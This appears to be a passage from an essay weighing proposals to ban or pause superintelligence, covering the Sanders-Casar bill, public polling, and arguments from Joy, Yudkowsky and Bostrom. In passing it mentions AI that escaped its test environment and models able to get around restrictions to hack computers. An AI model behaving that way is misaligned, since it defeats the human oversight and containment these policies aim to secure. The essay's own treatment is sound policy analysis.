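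By September 2026 the companies were making the same point about competition themselves. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign page, says that the heads of all four leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, and that more than 1,300 of their employees had asked governments to make one possible "because no one can stop alone". These calls can be read cynically, since companies give up nothing by asking for a slowdown while no government imposes one, but they are also what people caught in a prisoner's dilemma ought to say.

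Governments are in a race too. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said at the United Nations in September, adding that the United States was far ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is like the companies' reason for not stopping, except that the competitors are countries, and it is why nearly every proposal for a ban also mentions a treaty.

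### From six months to a prohibition

The demands have grown since 2023, though not in a straight line.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The pause was meant to allow time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and other AI work could continue. Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, as he explained in *Time*. No leading laboratory paused.

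Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called the danger of AI causing human extinction "a global priority" and ranked it with nuclear war and pandemics. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The people building AI could publicly acknowledge the danger because the statement did not mention a ban, a pause or any other policy, and so committed them to nothing.

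The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would keep it in force until most scientists agreed that the work could go ahead safely and under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". Both conditions have to hold, so either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place. The statement sets no date for reviewing the ban. It also names no body to judge whether scientists agree or whether public support is strong enough, so a government that wanted to lift the ban early would have room to argue that both conditions had been met.

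Signatories understood the statement differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said that by definition people could neither understand nor control it. That does not follow from the definition Hardin gives, which is AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Whether anyone could control such a system is a separate question, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue at book length. Fry and Russell could both sign the statement because it leaves open whether its conditions will ever be met.

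The signatories were unusually varied, including five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, but they did not sign this call for a legal ban on what they were building.

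*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) sets out principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. Organisations endorsed it, whereas mostly individuals had signed the earlier statements. The endorsers include the Tech Institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. Several of these groups worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence, such as jobs or children.

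The same is true of Team Human, which YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them launched in autumn 2026. Its supporters sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", a smaller demand than a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The page around the statement also endorses the idea that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree, and proposes that governments track advanced chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. But of the three creators quoted on the page, one says she signed to protect the environment, another says she signed to fight misinformation, and only the third mentions AI that escaped its test environment. The campaign is good evidence that many people want AI to slow down, but rather poor evidence of how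 many accept the argument for a ban.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would establish a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a new government department to run both.

The bill's definition seems to have narrowed between the summary and the introduced text. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered AI that matched human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This moves the threshold from roughly AGI to something nearer superintelligence. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however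 it compares with people on other tasks.

The pause applies to advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter, but developers have since trained many models above it. The pause would begin immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This trigger is odd because an administration that opposed the scheme could leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause if the law were obeyed. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, would have to submit its plans before development, and could not release a system to the public without final approval.

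People who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also have to work with the State Department towards an international ban, and the sponsors list export controls as one way to achieve it.

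The bill's main problem is another clause, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models could already automate research to build smarter AI, and could get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would therefore outlaw products that people use now.

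Reason's objection is good. Casar could reply that a company might keep a model after removing the forbidden ability. That may work for help with making a pathogen, but it is much harder for AI research, because a model does that by writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, the same skills its customers pay for. The penalties make this worse for developers because they cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and one who goes ahead knowing that a forbidden trait might appear could be reckless in the ordinary legal sense.

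Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and did not want anyone to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". His organisation had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration six months earlier, so some of the coalition's support seems not to extend to specific legislation.

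The bill has not advanced in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Casar has started planning for the next Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that his shorter bill against recursive self-improvement might win some Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, where the term appears once, undefined.

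METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Supporters of a ban can cite this as evidence that a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, has started. The estimate also shows how hard it would be to decide where a ban should apply, because people are still doing the research with AI's help, and no obvious point separates a very useful tool from a system that improves itself.

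### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. The poll found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the existing state of unregulated development. The results do not support the summary by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the remaining 95 per cent must include people who wanted moderate rules and people who had no opinion. The relevant figure is the 64 per cent, but even that comes from a question that included the safety condition, and it is hard to favour building something before anyone agrees that it is safe.

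In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 under the headline *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. The other 28 per cent thought the pace about right or gave no opinion. The match with the earlier 64 per cent figure is a coincidence. This poll asked about speed, and respondents could have been thinking of jobs, fake videos or data centres.

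Team Human cites a third poll, by the progressive firm Data for Progress in September 2026, in which 68 per cent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. This poll comes closest to the Sanders-Casar bill, but it combines two policies, so someone who wanted only the pause had no clear way to answer.

Together, the polls are fairly good evidence that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. They are much weaker evidence of how many would support the bill after hearing about its costs, because none of the questions mentioned any. The statement's second condition for lifting the ban, public buy-in, would be just as hard to measure.

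### Broad or fine-grained?

On paper, a ban on superintelligence seems to fit what Kurzweil calls fine-grained relinquishment, because it would prohibit one dangerous capability and let the rest of the field continue. Hardin's announcement promises "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education.

A narrow ban is harder to write for superintelligence than for nanotechnology. A free-living replicator is a distinct device that nanotechnological factories do not need, so a law could forbid replicators without restricting the factories. AI companies, however, build more capable systems by further training general ones, using the same methods that produced last year's useful systems, and their customers want greater ability. A ban therefore has to stop development some distance short of superintelligence, which also rules out the systems that fall between that point and the real danger.

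How much technology a prohibition would give up depends on where it sets the stopping point. Yudkowsky and Soares would set it very early. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they would forbid publishing research on more efficient AI methods. This would give up most of the frontier of the field, and the publication rule is close to Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of knowledge. The Sanders-Casar bill's permanent ban is fine-grained, but its pause is broader, covering every large model regardless of what it can do, and its list of precursors is potentially very broad. The 2025 statement does not specify a stopping point, so its signatories could mean any of these.

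Sobel's bill in Britain defines the forbidden system by its capability to neutralise, subvert or get round human authorities to a degree that could seriously damage national security, rather than by comparison with human intelligence. This is much nearer to what people fear. But while a regulator could test a model's reasoning with an examination, it is far from clear how anyone would test whether a model could subvert a government without letting it try. The bill also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors, so it meets the same difficulty as the American one.

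Supporters of the ban want to give up something narrow, but critics are often right that the law would have to cover more. Joy's essay had much the same gap between what he wanted to give up and what would have to be restricted. The texts of 2025 and 2026 improve on his essay by naming a single thing to prohibit, and the bill adds penalties and an agency to apply them.

| | Joy's essay, 2000 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 |
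|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The "too dangerous" parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with no list | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | AI that beats humans in most domains or could disempower humanity, and any system with one of six precursor traits |
| Reason | Things that copy themselves, made by individuals with the right knowledge, would spread faster than any safe defence | Nobody knows how to control it, and the public has not agreed to it | Companies are losing control of their systems and have not acted on their promises to stop |
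| Duration | No term given | Until both conditions hold | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| Condition for lifting | None given | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | None for the ban, short of repeal. The pause ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| Means | Limits on the pursuit of knowledge, with inspections. By 2003, scientists policing themselves under an oath | A prohibition, with no enforcer named | A federal department, charters, up to 20 years in prison, the "corporate death penalty", export controls and international agreements |

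## The reply that relinquishment is impossible

Within about a year of Joy's essay, several critics replied that if nobody can stop a technology, there is little point in asking whether somebody should. People still make this argument to supporters of a ban on superintelligence. They may mean that a ban would not even delay the technology by a useful amount, or only that a ban would not last forever. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it does little to weaken a proposal like the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose ban would last only until scientists agree that the work is safe and the public accepts it.

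### No single project to stop

Kurzweil objected that nobody could cancel nanotechnology because it was not a single project. Engineers in every industry were making things smaller for their own reasons, and nanotechnology would be the eventual result. A government that wanted to prevent it would have to stop chipmakers, drug companies and instrument makers from taking their next step, although no particular step would turn ordinary miniaturisation into nanotechnology. Each step was also profitable. Kurzweil thought that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for a person, a company or a country.

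This reply is a strong objection to giving up a whole field, or even to delaying it, since cancelling any one project would hardly slow a trend that hundreds of firms are following. It is much weaker when the proposal is to give up a particular machine. Chipmakers have kept shrinking their circuits for another 26 years, yet nobody has built Drexler's assembler, let alone a replicator that can live in the wild. Miniaturisation may have made such machines easier to build, but somebody would still have to want one and spend years designing it. Kurzweil more or less accepted this. He supported a guideline against replicators that can live in the wild, and described his disagreement with Joy as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

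### Lions and lambs

Kurzweil also argued that the good and bad uses of technology are too entangled for anyone to keep only the good ones. He quoted Kaczynski, who pointed out that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agreed about the entanglement but disagreed that the harm outweighed the good.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) had made the same argument 45 years earlier in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an article published in *Fortune* while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Climate control was one of his examples, because anyone who learned how to improve the weather would also learn how to use it as a weapon.

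Von Neumann's evidence was military secrecy. Officials had worked hard to keep secret science apart from open science, and each success had lasted perhaps five years. He guessed that any attempt to divide a field into useful and harmful subjects would fail within ten years. He saw that this is a bigger problem for a ban than for secrecy, because a few years' lead is valuable in an arms race, whereas he thought a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. His evidence is therefore quite encouraging for proposals that only aim to buy time, such as the 2023 open letter's request for a six-month pause.

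Von Neumann went on to argue that, because of this entanglement, a country that secretly kept the harmful technique would gain a military advantage over those that gave it up, so a ban would have to be worldwide. But an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous, and then nobody would need the ban. This argument is clever, but it treats enforcement as all or nothing. Rivals can agree about one weapon while disagreeing about everything else, and the United States decided to give up biological weapons, a decision Joy cited, without waiting for a world authority.

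His main objection was cultural. He thought that prohibiting invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. That was a reasonable view in 1955, when the countries most damaged by the war had rebuilt their industries with enthusiasm. The objection is weaker in 2026, when most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

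### Six billion people

Joy had written about holding back if "we could agree, as a species". In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More replied that the six billion people then alive would never agree to give up technologies that offered them military power and enormous benefits, including medicine that many of them badly needed. He argued that less cautious developers would refuse even Kurzweil's narrower limits. He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding, and that trying to force it on people would replace a utopian fantasy with a "frightening dystopia".

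Unanimous, voluntary agreement is hopeless, as More argued, but no law depends on it. Whether a ban can work depends on how many people could build the forbidden technology and whether everyone else could stop them. Joy's remedy becomes less workable to the extent that he was right about the danger, because a ban on things that individuals could make from knowledge alone would have to reach almost everyone.

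People who fear a technology that only a few organisations can build do not have this problem. They have to persuade or coerce only a small number of companies and governments, though these may well be the most powerful in the world. More's argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban on home-made plagues, but much weaker against even a long ban on something that costs billions to build.

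### Once is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) contains the most careful version of the argument that relinquishment is impossible. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, which hoped that "Friendly" AI, AI that reliably benefits people, would be built before dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky sorted technologies by what a ban on them would have to achieve. Cloning and genetically modified food have a large effect on society only if they become common, so a ban works if it keeps them rare. He granted that a strong enough backlash might do this for human cloning, leaving it secretive, expensive and confined to a few countries. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", and a ban on these works only if nobody ever develops them. This is presumably because a single system able to copy or improve itself could transform the world.

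He then objected to Joy's use of the word "we". To write that "we" must relinquish AI, he argued, was "to postulate a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". People that united could more easily end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy. He argued that, at best, the United States and most other countries would adopt a policy against AI. Meanwhile computers would keep getting faster, which would bring AI within reach of countries without such a policy, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create it by accident. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could turn away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

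The comparison with hunger is not quite fair, because ending hunger takes continuous, expensive work by a great many people, while not building AI only requires people, possibly just a few, to refrain. Refraining can still be hard when a rival might go ahead, but the difficulty is different, and it is far from obvious that ending hunger would be easier.

The distinction between catalytic technologies and others is more useful, because it shows how a ban could succeed as a delay but fail as a permanent solution. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody evades the ban and builds the forbidden system. The chance that the ban survives *n* years is then 0.99^*n*, which is about 90 per cent for ten years, 61 per cent for 50 and 37 per cent for 100. The ban would almost certainly fail eventually, but it would last a century on average. A ban on cloning with the same annual rate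 of cheating would hardly be a failure, because one clone does not undo it.

Yudkowsky argued that the annual chance of the ban failing would rise above 1 per cent as computers improved, so the ban would fail sooner. For a ban to have a real chance of lasting for ever, that annual chance would have to fall towards zero fairly quickly, which would require the world to become steadily better at preventing something that was becoming steadily easier. This is a good argument against permanent abstention. It does not show that delay is impossible, and Yudkowsky did not say that it was. He objected to the consequences of delay, writing that stopping development made sense only if getting a technology a few years later was worth letting a state or faction outside the agreement build it first.

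His classification is also somewhat dated. Companies have since developed many powerful AI models, which have changed society in the ordinary way, through widespread use. If "catalytic" applies to anything in AI, it applies to superintelligence, or to any earlier system that could improve itself without human help.

### The general claim of inevitability

Some writers hold that people will eventually build every technology they can. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of this claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

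Bostrom's reason for the conjecture was that a neglected capability does not stay difficult to reach. Researchers may find an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make it so easy that "even a tiny effort" is enough. He pointed out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to reach. Or a capability might be reachable by only one route, which people never take even though other research continues. A permanently successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming the conclusion.

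The conjecture gives no dates, so it is also compatible with long delays. Bostrom allowed that funding decisions could bring some capabilities forward, and that the results might depend on the order in which capabilities arrived. He added that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it. His position therefore allows for a policy of building defences first.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom later considered a world in which some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people greatly changed how they govern themselves. If we live in such a world, and research will reach that level unless it stops altogether, then refusing dangerous inventions one at a time will not be enough.

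Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Bostrom. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they argue that AI able to replace human workers will arrive whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship, and say that barriers can only delay the stream's arrival at the bottom. They expect roughly the same technologies to appear "in roughly the same order" regardless of human choices.

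Much of the evidence Barnett and colleagues give concerns simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available in about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

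These examples make a strong case that one inventor's refusal changes little. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had cheap aluminium anyway. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their story is poor evidence of what happens when governments do try. The sample is also biased, because a list of inventions made by several people leaves out any that were never made. Von Neumann's essay describes a possible example. He thought that spreading dark material over the polar ice to change the climate was already technically possible, at about the cost of a railway system, and he expected large-scale intervention within a few decades. Seventy years later no government has tried anything of the kind, although the difficulty of predicting the effects, which he also mentioned, may explain this better than restraint does.

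Barnett and colleagues discuss attempts at prevention, but set aside nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, and human cloning because any advantage from it would take decades to appear. This leaves the narrower thesis that nobody can permanently prevent a technology that gives its owners a quick and overwhelming advantage. They concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

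Whether superintelligence fits even the narrower thesis depends on whether its owners could control it. If they could, the incentive to build it would be immense. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the builders would die with everybody else, and a government that understood this would have no reason to try to build it first. The prediction that competition will force countries to build superintelligence is therefore partly a prediction about what their leaders will believe. A leader who mistakenly expects to keep control has the same incentive to build it as one who is right.

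In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Bostrom's conjecture permits this modest claim, and Barnett and colleagues' evidence does little to refute it. When two inventors arrive at the telephone at the same time, this shows that the telephone was ready to be invented, but not that it had to come before some other invention that nobody was funding.

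### What data centres change

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) argued that Yudkowsky's institute was worrying about the wrong people. Ideas might come from individual researchers, but the most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not $5,000 desktop machines. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on those organisations. The leading systems of 2026 look much more like the ones Hibbard described than like something Yudkowsky's hacker would build in a basement.

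This removes most of the force of Kurzweil's argument about scattered projects, at least for the hardware, because a government can find a very large building full of specialised chips much more easily than it can identify the moment when miniaturisation becomes nanotechnology. It also reduces More's six billion people to a few companies and the states that host them, so the problem becomes rivalry among a few powerful parties. The entanglement argument still applies almost unchanged, because the same data centre and methods can produce a model that helps with drug discovery and one that helps to build its successor. The argument about catalytic technology also still applies, if one superintelligence really would be enough.

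Growing computing power is the difficult case, because the need for data centres may only delay the lone hacker. Hibbard's two prices differ by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If the cost of computing halved every two years, roughly the rate Yudkowsky assumed for chips in 2001, a system that first needed the $5 billion computer would run on the $5,000 one after 40 years. If better algorithms also halved the amount of computing required every year, it would take about 13 years. These rates are assumptions, and real progress may be faster or slower. But the estimates suggest that the need for data centres makes a delay of years or decades much more feasible, while doing little to help a permanent ban succeed without ever restricting chips or research.

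### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky now calls for the kind of policy that he rejected in 2001, and he took a long time to get there.

By 2010 one of the supports for Yudkowsky's earlier argument had weakened. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster computers alone would not solve it. They still cited Joy to disagree with him, writing that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offered would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". That is milder than Yudkowsky's 2001 phrase, "implausible to the point of impossibility", but he had six co-authors on the 2010 paper, so the softer wording may not show any change in his own view.

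In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky sounded more pessimistic about delay than he had in 2001. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky imagined an island research project rather than a ban. It would match the pay of the best hedge funds and let people work on AI without publishing results that brought the danger closer. Without magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers.

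Eliezer Yudkowsky last stated the old position, that relinquishment is impossible, in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for despair published in 2022. He wrote that people could not just decide against building AGI, because graphics chips (GPUs, the processors used to train AI) were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only put off the deadline for making AGI safe, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth.

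About a year later, in TIME in March 2023, he called for something close to that exception, an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs with no exemption for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved, which addresses the problem that training would need less and less computing power. He also wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a data centre outside it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

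One reason he gave was that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and nobody had a plan for avoiding this. He also argued that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half that long. Many researchers in the companies, he said, privately feared a catastrophe but believed they could not stop work on their own. He had also heard that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI, which gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

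He did not say that he had been wrong about human unity. In notes added over the next two days, he wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable even if many people recognized the danger. He thought a coalition of nuclear powers might manage without the others if it was willing to use force against a country that went ahead. In 2001 he had considered a ban by most of the world's governments and dismissed it because computing would go on improving elsewhere. The coalition he described in 2023 would restrict computing and act against places outside it.

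He wrote that he expected everyone to die, and that he had spent 20 years trying to create other options because he doubted that this last resort was really available. His reversal was therefore much more about what people should attempt than about what they were likely to do.

His writings suggest a further explanation, though he does not state it in the essay. In 2001 he thought that making an AI friendly would take at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work of building it. By 2023 he thought it might take more than 30 years. Someone has good reason to hurry to build a safe AI first if they expect it to be nearly as easy as building a dangerous one, but not if they expect it to take decades longer.

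The arrival of enormous training runs may also have helped change his mind, since his 2023 plan depends on finding them. This is an inference too, and it can hardly be the whole explanation, because in 2022, when companies were already training large models on big clusters, he was still writing that GPUs were everywhere.

By 2025, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares were treating the argument from cheaper computing as a reason to hurry. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask how anyone could stop everybody without putting spyware on every computer, and answer briefly, "By acting soon". They want to ban research as well as limit chips, because more breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times*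 that he would count the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down.

The two men no longer regard such a treaty as unrealistic in itself. In the supplement's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that some nations might be reckless enough to proceed, and argue that a ban would therefore need serious monitoring and enforcement. Their remaining doubt is whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger. Trump's speech to the United Nations in September 2026, which presented superintelligence as a prize for whichever country reaches it first, suggests that he does not.

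## The reply that relinquishment would do more harm than good

People may oppose a ban even if they think it could hold back a technology for decades. Joy's critics argued that relinquishment would prevent the technology from saving lives, leave careful people defenseless while reckless ones carried on, and restrict free inquiry. These objections do not all apply to the same ban, because the most benefits are lost if a ban works perfectly, whereas reckless people get ahead only if it partly fails.

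### Lives lost while waiting

In 2000 Kurzweil asked, rhetorically, whether society should tell millions of people with cancer that it was cancelling every bioengineered treatment because someone might misuse the same technology. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, More shared Joy's worry about human extinction but saw it "happening everyday, one by one", and called ageing and death a "serial extinction". He argued that people had talked themselves into thinking death was natural, or even desirable, because it had always seemed inevitable.

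Kurzweil's question is a good reply to anyone who wants to give up genetic engineering altogether. It has little force against Joy, who feared engineered plagues but wanted to keep golden rice, because a ban on designing plagues would not stop any cancer treatment. More's argument is a bigger problem for people who want to ban superintelligence. They would be giving up a system that might cure ageing, and nobody can say how many of its cures people could find without it.

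How much harm delay does depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted people who could live in the future, and concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He took a group of galaxies with about 10^13 stars and supposed that 10^10 people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling these stars prevents more than ten trillion people from ever living. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, and even ten million years is only one per cent of a billion, while extinction loses the whole future.

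This reasoning strongly favours a ban that works. However, Bostrom noted that the conclusion changes on a "person-affecting" view, which counts harm to actual people but doesn't count it as a loss if possible people never exist. People alive today benefit only if the technology arrives before they die, so someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the certainty that people will otherwise age and die.

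### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what the person-affecting view implies. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejected the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thought superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

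His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it, and that if it works, everyone will permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

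Waiting is a third choice, because safety research may reduce the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, and let that risk shrink at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch, in years from now, is then

*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately if this comes out negative. Each year of waiting costs some people their lives and makes the launch somewhat safer, and *T* is the point at which the cost catches up with the gain.

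If the risk is 50 per cent today and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year, the best wait in the model is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years. If research cut it by only 1 per cent a year, it would be best to launch at once, because waiting would gain so little.

These results depend on how people value the future. If they discount future years of life by 3 per cent a year, the same 50 per cent risk with 1 per cent annual progress justifies a wait of 29 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between now and never falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a poor summary of the model's results.

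Bostrom also favoured reaching AGI quickly and pausing there, because he expected safety research to speed up once researchers could study a working system. He called this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent and people can speed up development. The best plan is then to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would instead stop development before anyone had AGI.

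Two of the model's assumptions make waiting look worse than it is. The first is an annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the eight billion people alive. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but for waits of a few years the model overstates the deaths from delay roughly threefold. The second assumption is that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut deaths quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach the whole world. Unless superintelligence could shorten these steps too, many of the people he hopes to save would die anyway.

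The moral assumption matters even more. In a discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. The critic is right about the arithmetic, since a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can already expect. Bostrom answered that he did not claim the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but few governments would be indifferent to their country having no future.

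Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not on its own support any particular policy, but readers can easily miss this qualification. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### Censorship of inquiry

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Joy took an extreme position for precaution, and Dyson agreed to take an extreme one for liberty to make the debate interesting. Dyson described the exchange in *The Future Needs Us!* (2003), a review of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* for The New York Review of Books. He accepted that the dangers were real and quoted the list of remedies Joy had published in the *Washington Post*.

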